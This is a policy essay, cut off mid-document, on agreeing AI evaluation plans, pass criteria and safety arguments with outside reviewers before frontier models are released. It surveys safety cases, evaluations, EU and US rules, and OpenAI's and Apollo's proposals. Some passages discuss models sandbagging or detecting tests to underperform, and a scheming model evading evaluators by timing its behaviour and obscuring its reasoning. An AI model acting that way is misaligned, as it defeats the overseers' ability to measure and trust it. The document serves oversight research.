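# Agreeing AI evaluation plans and safety arguments with reviewers before a model is finished

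## Safety cases, evaluations and the short time before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the capabilities of the best existing models. Before a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases one, its staff test it for abilities that could do great harm, like helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and decide whether it is safe enough to release. Outside organisations, some of them part of government, check some of that work, often with only days to do it.

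### How developers make a frontier model

In pre-training, developers collect and filter a huge amount of text, images and other data and feed it to the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

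Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training makes it usable. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, run tests, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. Along the way they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the long technical document released with those models, calls them "snapshots". It also mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful requests, and releases it.

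Nobody specifies in advance what a model will be able to do. Its abilities come from training, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at a mathematical objective such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers cannot identify these abilities by examining the weights, because what the model has learnt is spread across all of them and the available techniques for interpreting them need major simplifying assumptions. Developers therefore have no equivalent of the drawings that let an engineer estimate what load a bridge will bear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they cannot always predict what a new training run will produce.

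Developers test a model to find out what it can do, but the results can become outdated after release. Better software around the model, or more computing power while it works on a problem, can improve its performance without changing its weights.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a document that explains why a model's scores on particular tests mean that releasing it in a particular way carries an acceptable risk. It is needed because the scores alone do not show that the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

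Safety cases come from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal start to British nuclear power in 1965. They spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the previous approach, in which a company showed that its design followed a set of product rules. The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

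Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate the division with an imaginary model.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Here the model has a trillion weights, anyone with a free account can reach it through the developer's interface, and a second AI system watches for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for some further training. Once actual improvements exceed that margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

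The objectives define "safe enough". In the example, the yearly probability that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million.

The arguments connect that objective to things a tester can observe. In the example, the developer makes an inability argument, claiming that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or its user tries. The developer breaks this into three smaller claims: a certain list of capabilities covers the routes to catastrophe, a model below a stated level on each capability could not cause a catastrophe, and this model is below every level.

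The evidence for the smaller claims includes a report on how the developer identified the risks, expert advice on where to set the thresholds, the test results and the code that produced them, a report from outside specialists who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much users might improve it after release.

Tests of language models produce scores rather than probabilities of mass death. Getting from a score to a figure like one in ten million takes a good deal of expert judgement about what an attacker would need and what the model would add. Buhl and colleagues offer their example only as an illustration, and they expect early safety cases to use looser objectives. The usual substitute for a probability target is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

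Developers already argue this way in the documents they publish with their models, though they seldom call the argument a safety case. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company could therefore still argue inability for novel weapons, the higher threshold, but had to rely on safeguards for known ones.

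As models improve, safety cases will rely more on showing that safeguards hold, or that a capable model will not misuse its abilities, and the methods for showing either are much less settled. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. One response has been to draft argument templates, which set out the claims and reasoning but leave the evidence to be filled in.

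### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The evidence for an inability argument comes mainly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model has knowledge or skills that someone could use to cause serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main kinds, which differ greatly in cost.

The cheapest kind of evaluation is a set of questions, and another AI model marks the answers against a scheme written by human experts. In a more expensive kind, testers give the model software tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden inside a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. A human uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The task has to be a harmless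 substitute, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen, and the testers have to show that the substitute is a fair one.

The Institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, but its red-teamers cover fewer subjects than those tests do and usually try each scenario only once.

How well a model does on any of these depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its best performance, an effort called elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, adjust settings such as the one that controls how varied the model's answers are, train the model further on similar tasks, work around its safeguards, or build software that lets it use the internet and check its own work.

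Limited testing time is a serious problem for an inability argument. A success proves that a model can do a dangerous task, but a failure shows only that it failed with the prompts, tools and days the testers had. A criminal group with six months might do better. The AI Security Institute says it is a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. A model may also sandbag, performing worse under evaluation than it does elsewhere, which researchers have observed in experiments.

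Testers will instead overestimate the model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the Institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

Evaluation results also depend on the kind of access testers have. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings and retrain it as they choose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access reduces false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability the model has. Deeper access also exposes more of the company's secrets to outsiders, who could leak them.

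### Who reviews, and how long they have

Company staff do most of the testing and are the first to check it. Anthropic ran most of its September 2026 evaluations in-house. A careful company separates the people who write the safety case from those who look for flaws in it and those who decide on release, but all of them work for the company.

Outside reviewers add independence, though some are more independent than others. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, can contradict a developer, which its own employees may find difficult, but they depend on the developer for access. Government institutes can also draw on secret information about weapons and attackers. Regulators may have legal powers. In nuclear power, for example, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. Frontier AI instead has a mix of company policies and newer laws. The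 AI Security Institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

Reviewing a safety case properly takes expertise and time because the reviewer has to do more than run tests. According to Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer has to judge whether the smaller claims together establish the objective, whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether a sample of the results holds up when someone else repeats the work.

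Outside reviewers lack time. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They find no company that appears to have given more than 20, so the top of the range looks almost theoretical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate for most evaluations, but the window is often much shorter. With three weeks or less, evaluators find the obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build software to get the best from it or repeat failed runs.

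The AI Security Institute estimates, in planning figures it calls a work in progress, that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are concerning, testers move on to more manual work, which takes another one to two weeks. If those results are also worrying, full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study follow, which can take several weeks. Concerning results therefore lengthen the review as the release date approaches, and the whole sequence could easily exceed the four working weeks in the European code.

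The obvious remedy, a longer window, has drawbacks. Company staff must support the evaluators for longer, and the company may lose customers to a less cautious competitor if it delays the release. The model may also keep changing during testing, leaving the evaluators with a thorough report on a version that nobody will use.

Part of the trouble is that reviewers receive the argument, the choice of tests and the results all at once. Anthropic's September 2026 document has a small example. On a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were so near the top that it no longer separated one model from another) and because the targets were simulated people.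 Both reasons are sensible, but a reviewer who had seen the design beforehand could have raised the problem of simulated targets before any result depended on it.

The AI Security Institute already does some of this preparation on its own. It designs its experiments, and drafts and approves the outline of its report, before it starts work on a new model. That saves time during testing, but it does not commit the developer to anything.

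Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that research on frontier AI safety cases treats them as justifications written once the model is finished, whereas in other industries developers build the case alongside the system from the start. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the tests before release are one part of the argument. Their evidence is the published research, so the criticism may not apply to what companies draft in private. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues had already advised developers to sketch the safety case while planning a training run, and noted that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts.

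The proposal goes further than that advice by having the developer and the reviewer agree, before or during training, on the structure of the safety argument, the evidence it needs and the results that will count as a pass. At release, the reviewer checks only the results.

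## What it means to agree a plan in advance

In an advance agreement, a reviewer accepts an argument template, an evaluation plan or a pass criterion before the test results exist. The reviewer can be a regulator, a government institute or an independent organisation, but not the developer's own staff.

### What the two sides settle, how firmly and when

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its next model cannot break into a well-defended computer network. The argument template sets out why that inability would make release safe and which smaller claims have to be true. The evaluation plan states in writing which tests to run, how, on which version of the model, and how to read the results. It might list forty simulated networks with ten attempts at each, and state whether a run that crashes counts as a failure. The pass criterion is the rule for deciding based on the results, such as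 allowing release if the model breaks into fewer than two of the forty networks. The developer and reviewer can agree on any one of these and leave the others open. For example, the reviewer might accept the forty tests but still be disputing the two-network threshold in the week of release.

Agreements also vary in firmness. A developer may disclose a plan to the reviewer, who need not respond. The reviewer may comment on the plan without promising anything. A reviewer who accepts the plan makes a commitment by stating that the plan, properly carried out, would settle the matter. In a binding agreement, the reviewer may withdraw that acceptance only on stated grounds, as in some agreements between the US drug regulator and companies. Only acceptance and binding agreement count as advance agreement here.

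A developer can disclose a plan to a reviewer without the reviewer accepting it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit if the developer decided this beforehand and either made it public or shared it with a credible third party, who does not have to agree with it. Two sides can also agree a plan and keep it secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) the following month.

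How much an agreement can achieve depends on when it is made. Before training, both sides have only forecasts of what the model will do. At a checkpoint, they have scores from an unfinished version, which makes the plan better informed but also easier to tailor to the expected results. Once training is over, they know which model they have, but it is too late to do much of the work early. An agreement at that stage can still fix the outcome measures and the analysis before anyone sees the data, which is called prespecification. This stops a developer from choosing a lenient reading of a bad score. Any agreement made before the results are known gives that protection, but only an early one saves much time.

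*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US regulator modelled on aircraft certification, comes closest to the full idea of agreeing a plan in advance. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's performance at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range for each, and waits for permission to start. During training, the regulator takes the lead in writing a list of requirements for release, and the developer takes the lead in planning tests to show that the model meets each one. Afterwards, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results, repeating some of the tests itself.

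### Arrangements that look similar

A company that sets its own capability thresholds has fixed them in advance, but nobody outside the company has agreed to them, so it can revise them without asking anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 25% for third-party validation of its risk models because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves them.

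A general technical standard comes from outside and applies to every developer, while an advance agreement concerns a particular model. Buhl and colleagues note that general rules are public and easy to check but slow to change, so an outdated rule can lock in poor practice. An advance agreement may well draw on a standard. For example, the two sides could adopt a standard test and then agree what score this model needs, given who will be able to use it.

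A licence is permission to do something, whereas an advance agreement settles only how the reviewer will decide. In *Certified Safe*, the two sides draft the requirements and the test plan during training, and the regulator verifies both once it has the finished model. The developer still may not release the model until the results meet the requirements. A licence may also cover training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments for outside feedback, and might eventually need approval before they train. That approval would not settle what the finished model has to score. A nonprofit with no legal powers can make an advance agreement but cannot grant a licence.

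In ordinary pre-release testing, evaluators start with a model and find out what it can do. Outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through a software interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). They may have signed a contract beforehand about access, security and publication, but such a contract doesn't define what a score means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that the criteria for passing an evaluation are often implicit.

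### Four borderline cases

Researchers can publish a detailed plan for testing models that do not exist yet without any reviewer agreeing to it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) deals with p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until one gives the wanted result. The researchers first tried their method on 14 existing language models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for excluding answers, the thresholds, and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then tested six models that came out later. No reviewer had accepted the plan, so this was prespecification without agreement. A developer who did the same could show that it had not moved the threshold, but the reviewer would still have to work out, in the last weeks before release, whether the threshold was any good.

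If a government institute receives a developer's plan and raises no objection, it has not necessarily agreed to the plan. It may approve, or the only person there who understood the plan may not have had time to respond. Silence counts as acceptance only if both sides have agreed beforehand that it will and set a deadline for objections. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, recommends that companies share information before a training run, including its expected dates, the computing power it will use, the capabilities they expect, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. He thinks this could help institutes have staff ready and might speed up evaluation, but receiving the information does not commit an institute to anything.

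An advance agreement is weaker if the developer has already seen results from a checkpoint. Suppose the developer knows that the model solved 10% of the test tasks two-thirds of the way through training, and then proposes 40% as the limit. This still counts as agreeing in advance, because the finished model has not been tested, but the developer already had a fair idea that it would pass. The agreement is stronger if the reviewer has seen the same checkpoint scores or if the final test uses new tasks. The p-hacking researchers also knew their early results when they set their thresholds, but they openly presented that stage as a pilot and relied on a new model for confirmation.

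Finally, the two sides may agree on the argument but not on a threshold. They have then agreed the argument template in advance, and the reviewer will not have to work through the reasoning again at release. But they will have left the most contentious decision, the threshold, until everyone knows which answer would allow the model to be released. Companies acting alone have also left thresholds unset. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger a response.

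### The argument for agreeing early

The argument for the proposal has five premises.

1. Review time before release is scarce.
2. Much of the work in a review does not depend on the results.
3. Developers and reviewers can specify that work early.
4. The agreement will hold when the results are unwelcome.
5. The model and its risks will not change so much that the plan stops fitting.

The first three give a reason and an opportunity to do work sooner. The other two are also necessary to the argument, because early work saves nothing if the reviewer has to redo it at release.

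Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors get days or weeks before a release, whereas certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. Review time would no longer be scarce if reviewers were present all along. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous review by outsiders with access like an employee's, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such reviewers. The paper concentrates on how companies use AI internally, so embedded reviewers may help less with decisions about release. There may also be a shortage of people, since Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at probably a few hundred full-time staff. Agreeing early shortens the final review without reducing the total work, and an organisation busy with one company's release may have nobody free to plan for another's.

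Some parts of a review do not depend on the results, so reviewers can do them before the model is finished. They can check whether the smaller claims add up to the main one, and decide whether a harmless laboratory task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. But if reviewers spend most of their time running tests and following up oddities, they can do little of their work early. Brundage and colleagues list some of what takes up that time: interface faults that appear only after a long run, tight limits on how many requests testers may send, and updates that invalidate earlier results. They also think loosely structured red-teaming remains essential for finding new kinds of failure, and that cannot start until there is a model to test. It is plausible that a significant part of a review can be done in advance, but how much is a guess until reviewers publish how they spend their time.

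Training is a natural time to plan. *Certified Safe* points out that it typically lasts several months, long enough for one team to monitor the model's progress while another writes the requirements and tests. But it rates both drawing up a complete list of requirements and demonstrating each one as "deep" problems, meaning that approval of this kind cannot succeed without significant further work. Very specific requirements are easy to check but may look thorough while missing a danger. The plan would also probably be ready only some time after training ends, since late checkpoints may show that it needs changing. Early planning fails, too, if the developer has not decided how it will release the model, or will not say. Belfield notes that companies may regard training dates and computing power as commercially sensitive.

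Whether an agreement holds depends on who can break it without serious consequences. Developers take part in most outside evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who want access to the next model may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. A developer that gets a bad score and has a launch date to meet will look hard for flaws in the test, and sometimes it will find real ones. The reviewer may also want to abandon the plan after seeing something alarming that it does not cover, and it would then be wrong to insist on the agreement. Both sides should therefore keep to the agreement when the results are inconvenient, but not when there is new evidence of danger. It is hard to specify in advance what will count as new evidence of danger, and if the two sides get it wrong, either the developer escapes a failed test or the reviewer has to honour a pass it no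 longer believes in.

The premise that the plan will still fit looks the weakest to me of the five on present evidence.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what evaluators must assume when they use current models to prepare for future ones. They must assume that they have thought of every relevant way the next model could cause harm, and that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to catch them. They must also assume that forecasts of ability are accurate, although forecasters have no track record yet. The paper concludes that nobody can currently robustly justify several of these assumptions, least of all for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own.

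*Certified Safe* gives a partial answer. If a checkpoint score falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and the regulator can demand stronger security or, in extreme cases, halt training. The two sides can also add requirements for features that nobody expected. Checking scores against forecasts catches surprises on the tests that are run, but an ability that no test covers will not show up as a missed forecast. A plan can also become unsuitable when its tests become too easy or when the developer retrains the model to fix a failure, so the two sides need a way to amend it.

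### An invented example: a ten-week review

The following figures are invented. A reviewer with one team needs ten weeks to review a finished model, doing one task after another.

| Task | Weeks | Can it move earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the structure of the argument | 1 | Yes |
| Settle the pass criteria with outside experts | 1 | Yes |
| Design the tests and try them on an older model | 2 | Yes |
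| Arrange access, security and contracts | 1 | Yes |
| Run the tests on the finished model | 2 | No |
| Red-team the finished model | 1 | No |
| Repeat a sample of the developer's own results | 1 | No |
| Weigh the results and write the report | 1 | No |

If the two sides finish the first four tasks during training, the review after training takes five weeks instead of ten, although the reviewer still does ten weeks of work in total.

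Suppose that on the last day of training the developer discovers that the model can operate an automated laboratory over the internet. The agreed argument on biological weapons assumed that a novice would lack the practical skill to follow the model's instructions, but a novice with access to such a laboratory might not need that skill. The rest of the plan is unaffected. The reviewer spends one week repairing that part of the argument and its pass criterion, and another designing a new test. The test can be run within the two weeks already set aside for testing. The review takes seven weeks in total. A reviewer starting from scratch would have known about the ability from the outset and needed only the usual ten weeks, so the agreement still saves three weeks.

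A different surprise could do far more damage: the model might be able to tell when it is being tested and deliberately perform worse. Every low score in the plan would then be suspect, and the reviewer would have to spend four weeks redoing the argument, the criteria and the tests. It could not use the four weeks of work it did on them during training, and only the week spent on access and contracts would still save time. The review would take nine weeks, compared with ten if there had been no agreement. A one-week dispute over whether the old agreement still applies would cancel that saving, and a two-week dispute would extend the review to eleven weeks, so the model would come out later than it would have with no agreement.

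## What frontier AI developers and governments already fix in advance

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have announced agreeing with an outside reviewer on a full safety argument, a list of evidence and a pass criterion before the results existed. Some may have done so privately, since companies rarely publish their contracts with evaluators. Developers mostly set their own thresholds and procedures in advance, then show them to a government or the public.

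### The 2024 commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" and afterwards, and to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. They also promised to publish how they were doing this, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, any details too sensitive to publish.

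The promises to assess risks early and to inform governments both include the words "as appropriate", so each company decides how much to do before training starts. The company itself also decides whether the risk is below the threshold. A government that receives the assessment has no formal role in accepting it.

Belfield tried to make the pledge specific by listing eight things that companies could share before a training run. Besides the dates, computing power, expected abilities and outside testers, the list includes a description of the training data (for example, how much of it is biological sequences), how the company plans to monitor the model during training, where the computing clusters are and who owns them, and the measures against theft and sabotage. Companies could publish some of this and share some only with governments. For example, a company might announce that its security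 is good enough to meet its commitments, but tell only the government which of five standard security levels it has reached.

The list is useful to a reviewer mainly because its items can be checked against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company forecast modest abilities from an enormous training run, a government could therefore ask it to explain why before the run began. Afterwards, the government could compare the forecast with the model's scores, and the number of weeks promised to outside testers with the number they got.

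Belfield expects little extra paperwork because companies already hold all this information. That is surely true of dates and computing power. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are harder to produce, and a company may not have one that it would want a government to rely on. A company that shared all eight items would tell the government who will test the model and for how long, but not which tests they will run or what score would stop the release.

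### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding, because it sets deadlines and is backed by a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, has to show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the safety chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2026.

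Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it manages severe risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the company defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and describes the precautions for each. These tiers work much like capability thresholds and are set before the results are known. The company also forecasts when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far and states its assumptions. It has to leave a safety margin in case its testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or users find a way round the safeguards.

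The company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A new company that notified late and used all the time allowed could leave the Office about one week to read the framework before launch, though established signatories should already have one on file.

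The code does require companies to plan some evaluations before training ends. In its framework, a company must name and justify the points at which it will run lighter, mostly automated tests, such as after using a certain amount of computing power or at a particular stage of development. It may continue development only while it judges the risk acceptable, so a bad result partway through training should affect whether it continues.

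The company can do the fuller assessment later, but must finish it before the model goes on the market. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report covering the risks, test results, safeguards and outside evaluators' findings. As artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises them, the code's measures don't require a company to agree a full evaluation plan with the AI Office before training ends, or require the Office to say whether a plan would be good enough.

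A signatory can therefore meet every deadline and still not know whether the Office accepts its tiers or tests. It may find out only when the Office asks for more information, possibly after the launch. An advance agreement would remove that uncertainty but limit the Office's freedom to change its mind.

### California, New York and frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or have begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, so it can apply to a company before it has a finished model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have heavier duties and must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, work with third parties and protect their model weights.

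Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, but the company still writes them and the state does not have to approve them. The fine also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose, because a precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one.

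Large developers also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The Office may therefore learn about a model before the public can use it, but it receives conclusions the company has already reached rather than a plan it could comment on.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this division of labour. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and has government bodies verify their claims. The main problem the report raises is that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce some of that evidence.

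That worry applies to advance agreements too, since the state would be accepting tests before anyone knew how well they worked. Compared with a statute, an agreement that covers one model and expires after its release carries less of this danger, but the danger grows if officials copy each agreement from the last one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires more detailed frameworks than California's law, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident where California usually gives them 15 days. Otherwise, Kodama and Chen consider the two laws very similar. More detail would help a reviewer, but it would not require New York to accept or reject the tests beforehand. Illinois has also adopted a framework modelled on California's, according to the Carnegie report.

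A company's own thresholds are weaker than an agreement with a reviewer, as a recent case shows. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The rewrite may be an improvement. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, which suggests it wasn't trying to save money on safety. But a threshold matters most when a model is about to cross it, and at that moment OpenAI could reopen the whole document without first persuading a reviewer.

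### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, are the closest thing to an advance agreement inside a company. They propose that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

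The procedure, as described by Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, has several steps:

- The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it keeps the model inside its test environment, and how it monitors the run.
- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
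- The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If staff fail to respond to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them. As written, they include much of what the proposal for early agreement needs: a written argument, a critic, and named people who must accept the argument before work continues. But all those people work for OpenAI. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check its claims, but the company's leaders hold the veto. The rules also mainly cover dangers during training, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, rather than public release.

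The procedure would be easy enough to adapt on paper, but persuading a company to give an outsider a veto would be much harder. An outside reviewer could write the dissent report or hold one of the vetoes, and the same document could include the criteria for release.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that several companies would share. At each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI reasons that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org, the proposal doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. A reviewer would need to know both before agreeing to an evaluation plan or safety argument.

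### Britain's advice without powers

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that risks were now emerging earlier, during development itself, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The Institute wants to develop better practices with companies, which could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not seeking to impose requirements. The statement strengthens the case for looking at models earlier because it comes from a government body, but it doesn't commit any developer to a plan or the Institute to a verdict.

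In any case, the Institute has little power to impose requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of any requirement for safety evidence before release, and of a power to stop a release.

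Those gaps would limit any advance agreement the Institute made. It could accept a developer's pass criterion and say publicly if the model failed it, but it could not make the developer hold the model back.

### Assessing the whole training run

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training as well as the finished model. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

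To go undetected in a test of the finished model, a scheming model would have to time its scheming well enough to avoid doing anything flagrant while people were watching, and its reasoning would have to be too hard to follow for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might show the same tendency more openly, before further training hid it. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

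The simplest version of Apollo's proposal resembles part of an evaluation plan. The evaluator sends a fixed set of tests to the developer, which runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Both sides have therefore settled the tests before either sees the results. Apollo prefers direct access to the checkpoints because its staff could then follow up anything odd, and a sensible plan would set aside time for this.

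Apollo also proposes inspecting the training data and rewards, because only the training records can show whether a model schemed during its actual training and was rewarded for it. That would be more alarming than scheming in an artificial situation, which checkpoint tests can show.

A third kind of assessment would examine the developer's decisions. Training often goes wrong, and developers respond by repairing a faulty task, going back to an earlier checkpoint or adding new examples. Each repair may be reasonable, but a developer that keeps correcting suspicious-looking reasoning can end up with a model whose reasoning only looks innocent. Apollo therefore wants developers to log what they saw and how they responded, and to share the log with reviewers. It concedes that nobody yet knows how much correction is too much, so developers and reviewers could agree now that the log will be kept,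 but it is too early to set a pass criterion for it.

Apollo does not expect training-run assessments to delay releases, because they would run alongside training. They would collect some of the evidence early. Agreeing the rules in advance could save time in a similar way, and a reviewer could do both.

The main obstacle is secrecy. Some material, such as training data, is valuable to a competitor only in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. Those limits don't protect a new algorithm, which may fit into two sentences that an evaluator will remember. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. It was describing work it hoped to do itself, so its optimism about cost and delay needs testing on a real run.

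### Resident examiners and an approved framework

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, would have a government regulator approve developers' evaluation plans. It published a blueprint for federal regulation in August 2026 and illustrated it with a story about an invented company, Unicorn AI. In *The Frontier Scenario*, Unicorn plans a training run large enough for the law to apply. It has 60 days to file a safety framework that explains how it will evaluate five kinds of risk, why those methods are good enough, and which capability thresholds will require safeguards or a report to the government. The regulator checks the framework against minimum standards, approves it and publishes it.

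A team of ten to twelve federal examiners then works inside the company, much as bank supervisors do at the largest American banks. They can read internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but they do not approve research or license training runs. Over time they learn which of the company's evaluations are serious, and they know to ask why if a test that used to take six weeks takes two.

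Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally. Specialists from a national laboratory get 30 days to test a version without safeguards, using tests that Unicorn has never seen. They can have longer only if they give a reason in writing. If they find nothing, Unicorn may go ahead. Outsiders must also validate the company's own test results before it releases the model publicly.

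This is closer to an advance agreement than anything in the European code or the state laws, because the regulator must approve the thresholds and the company's evaluation methods. However, the approval covers the company's models in general, and the government keeps its own tests secret, so the two sides have agreed which level of ability matters but not how the government will measure it.

In the story, that gap causes trouble when Unicorn's own tests put the model just below the threshold for cyberattacks, but the government's testers, who have better tools, get it to exceed the threshold. The regulator sends a letter, Unicorn has seven days to reply with a plan, and the two sides resolve the matter within a few weeks. In the meantime, Unicorn stops using the model internally because its approved framework requires this.

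A real company trying to protect a launch might be less cooperative. It could argue, perhaps correctly, that the secret tests did not measure the ability described in its framework. The company and the government could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on the kinds of task, the tools allowed and how to interpret the scores, while the government kept the individual tasks secret.

### Amodei's outline and the 60-to-90-day wait

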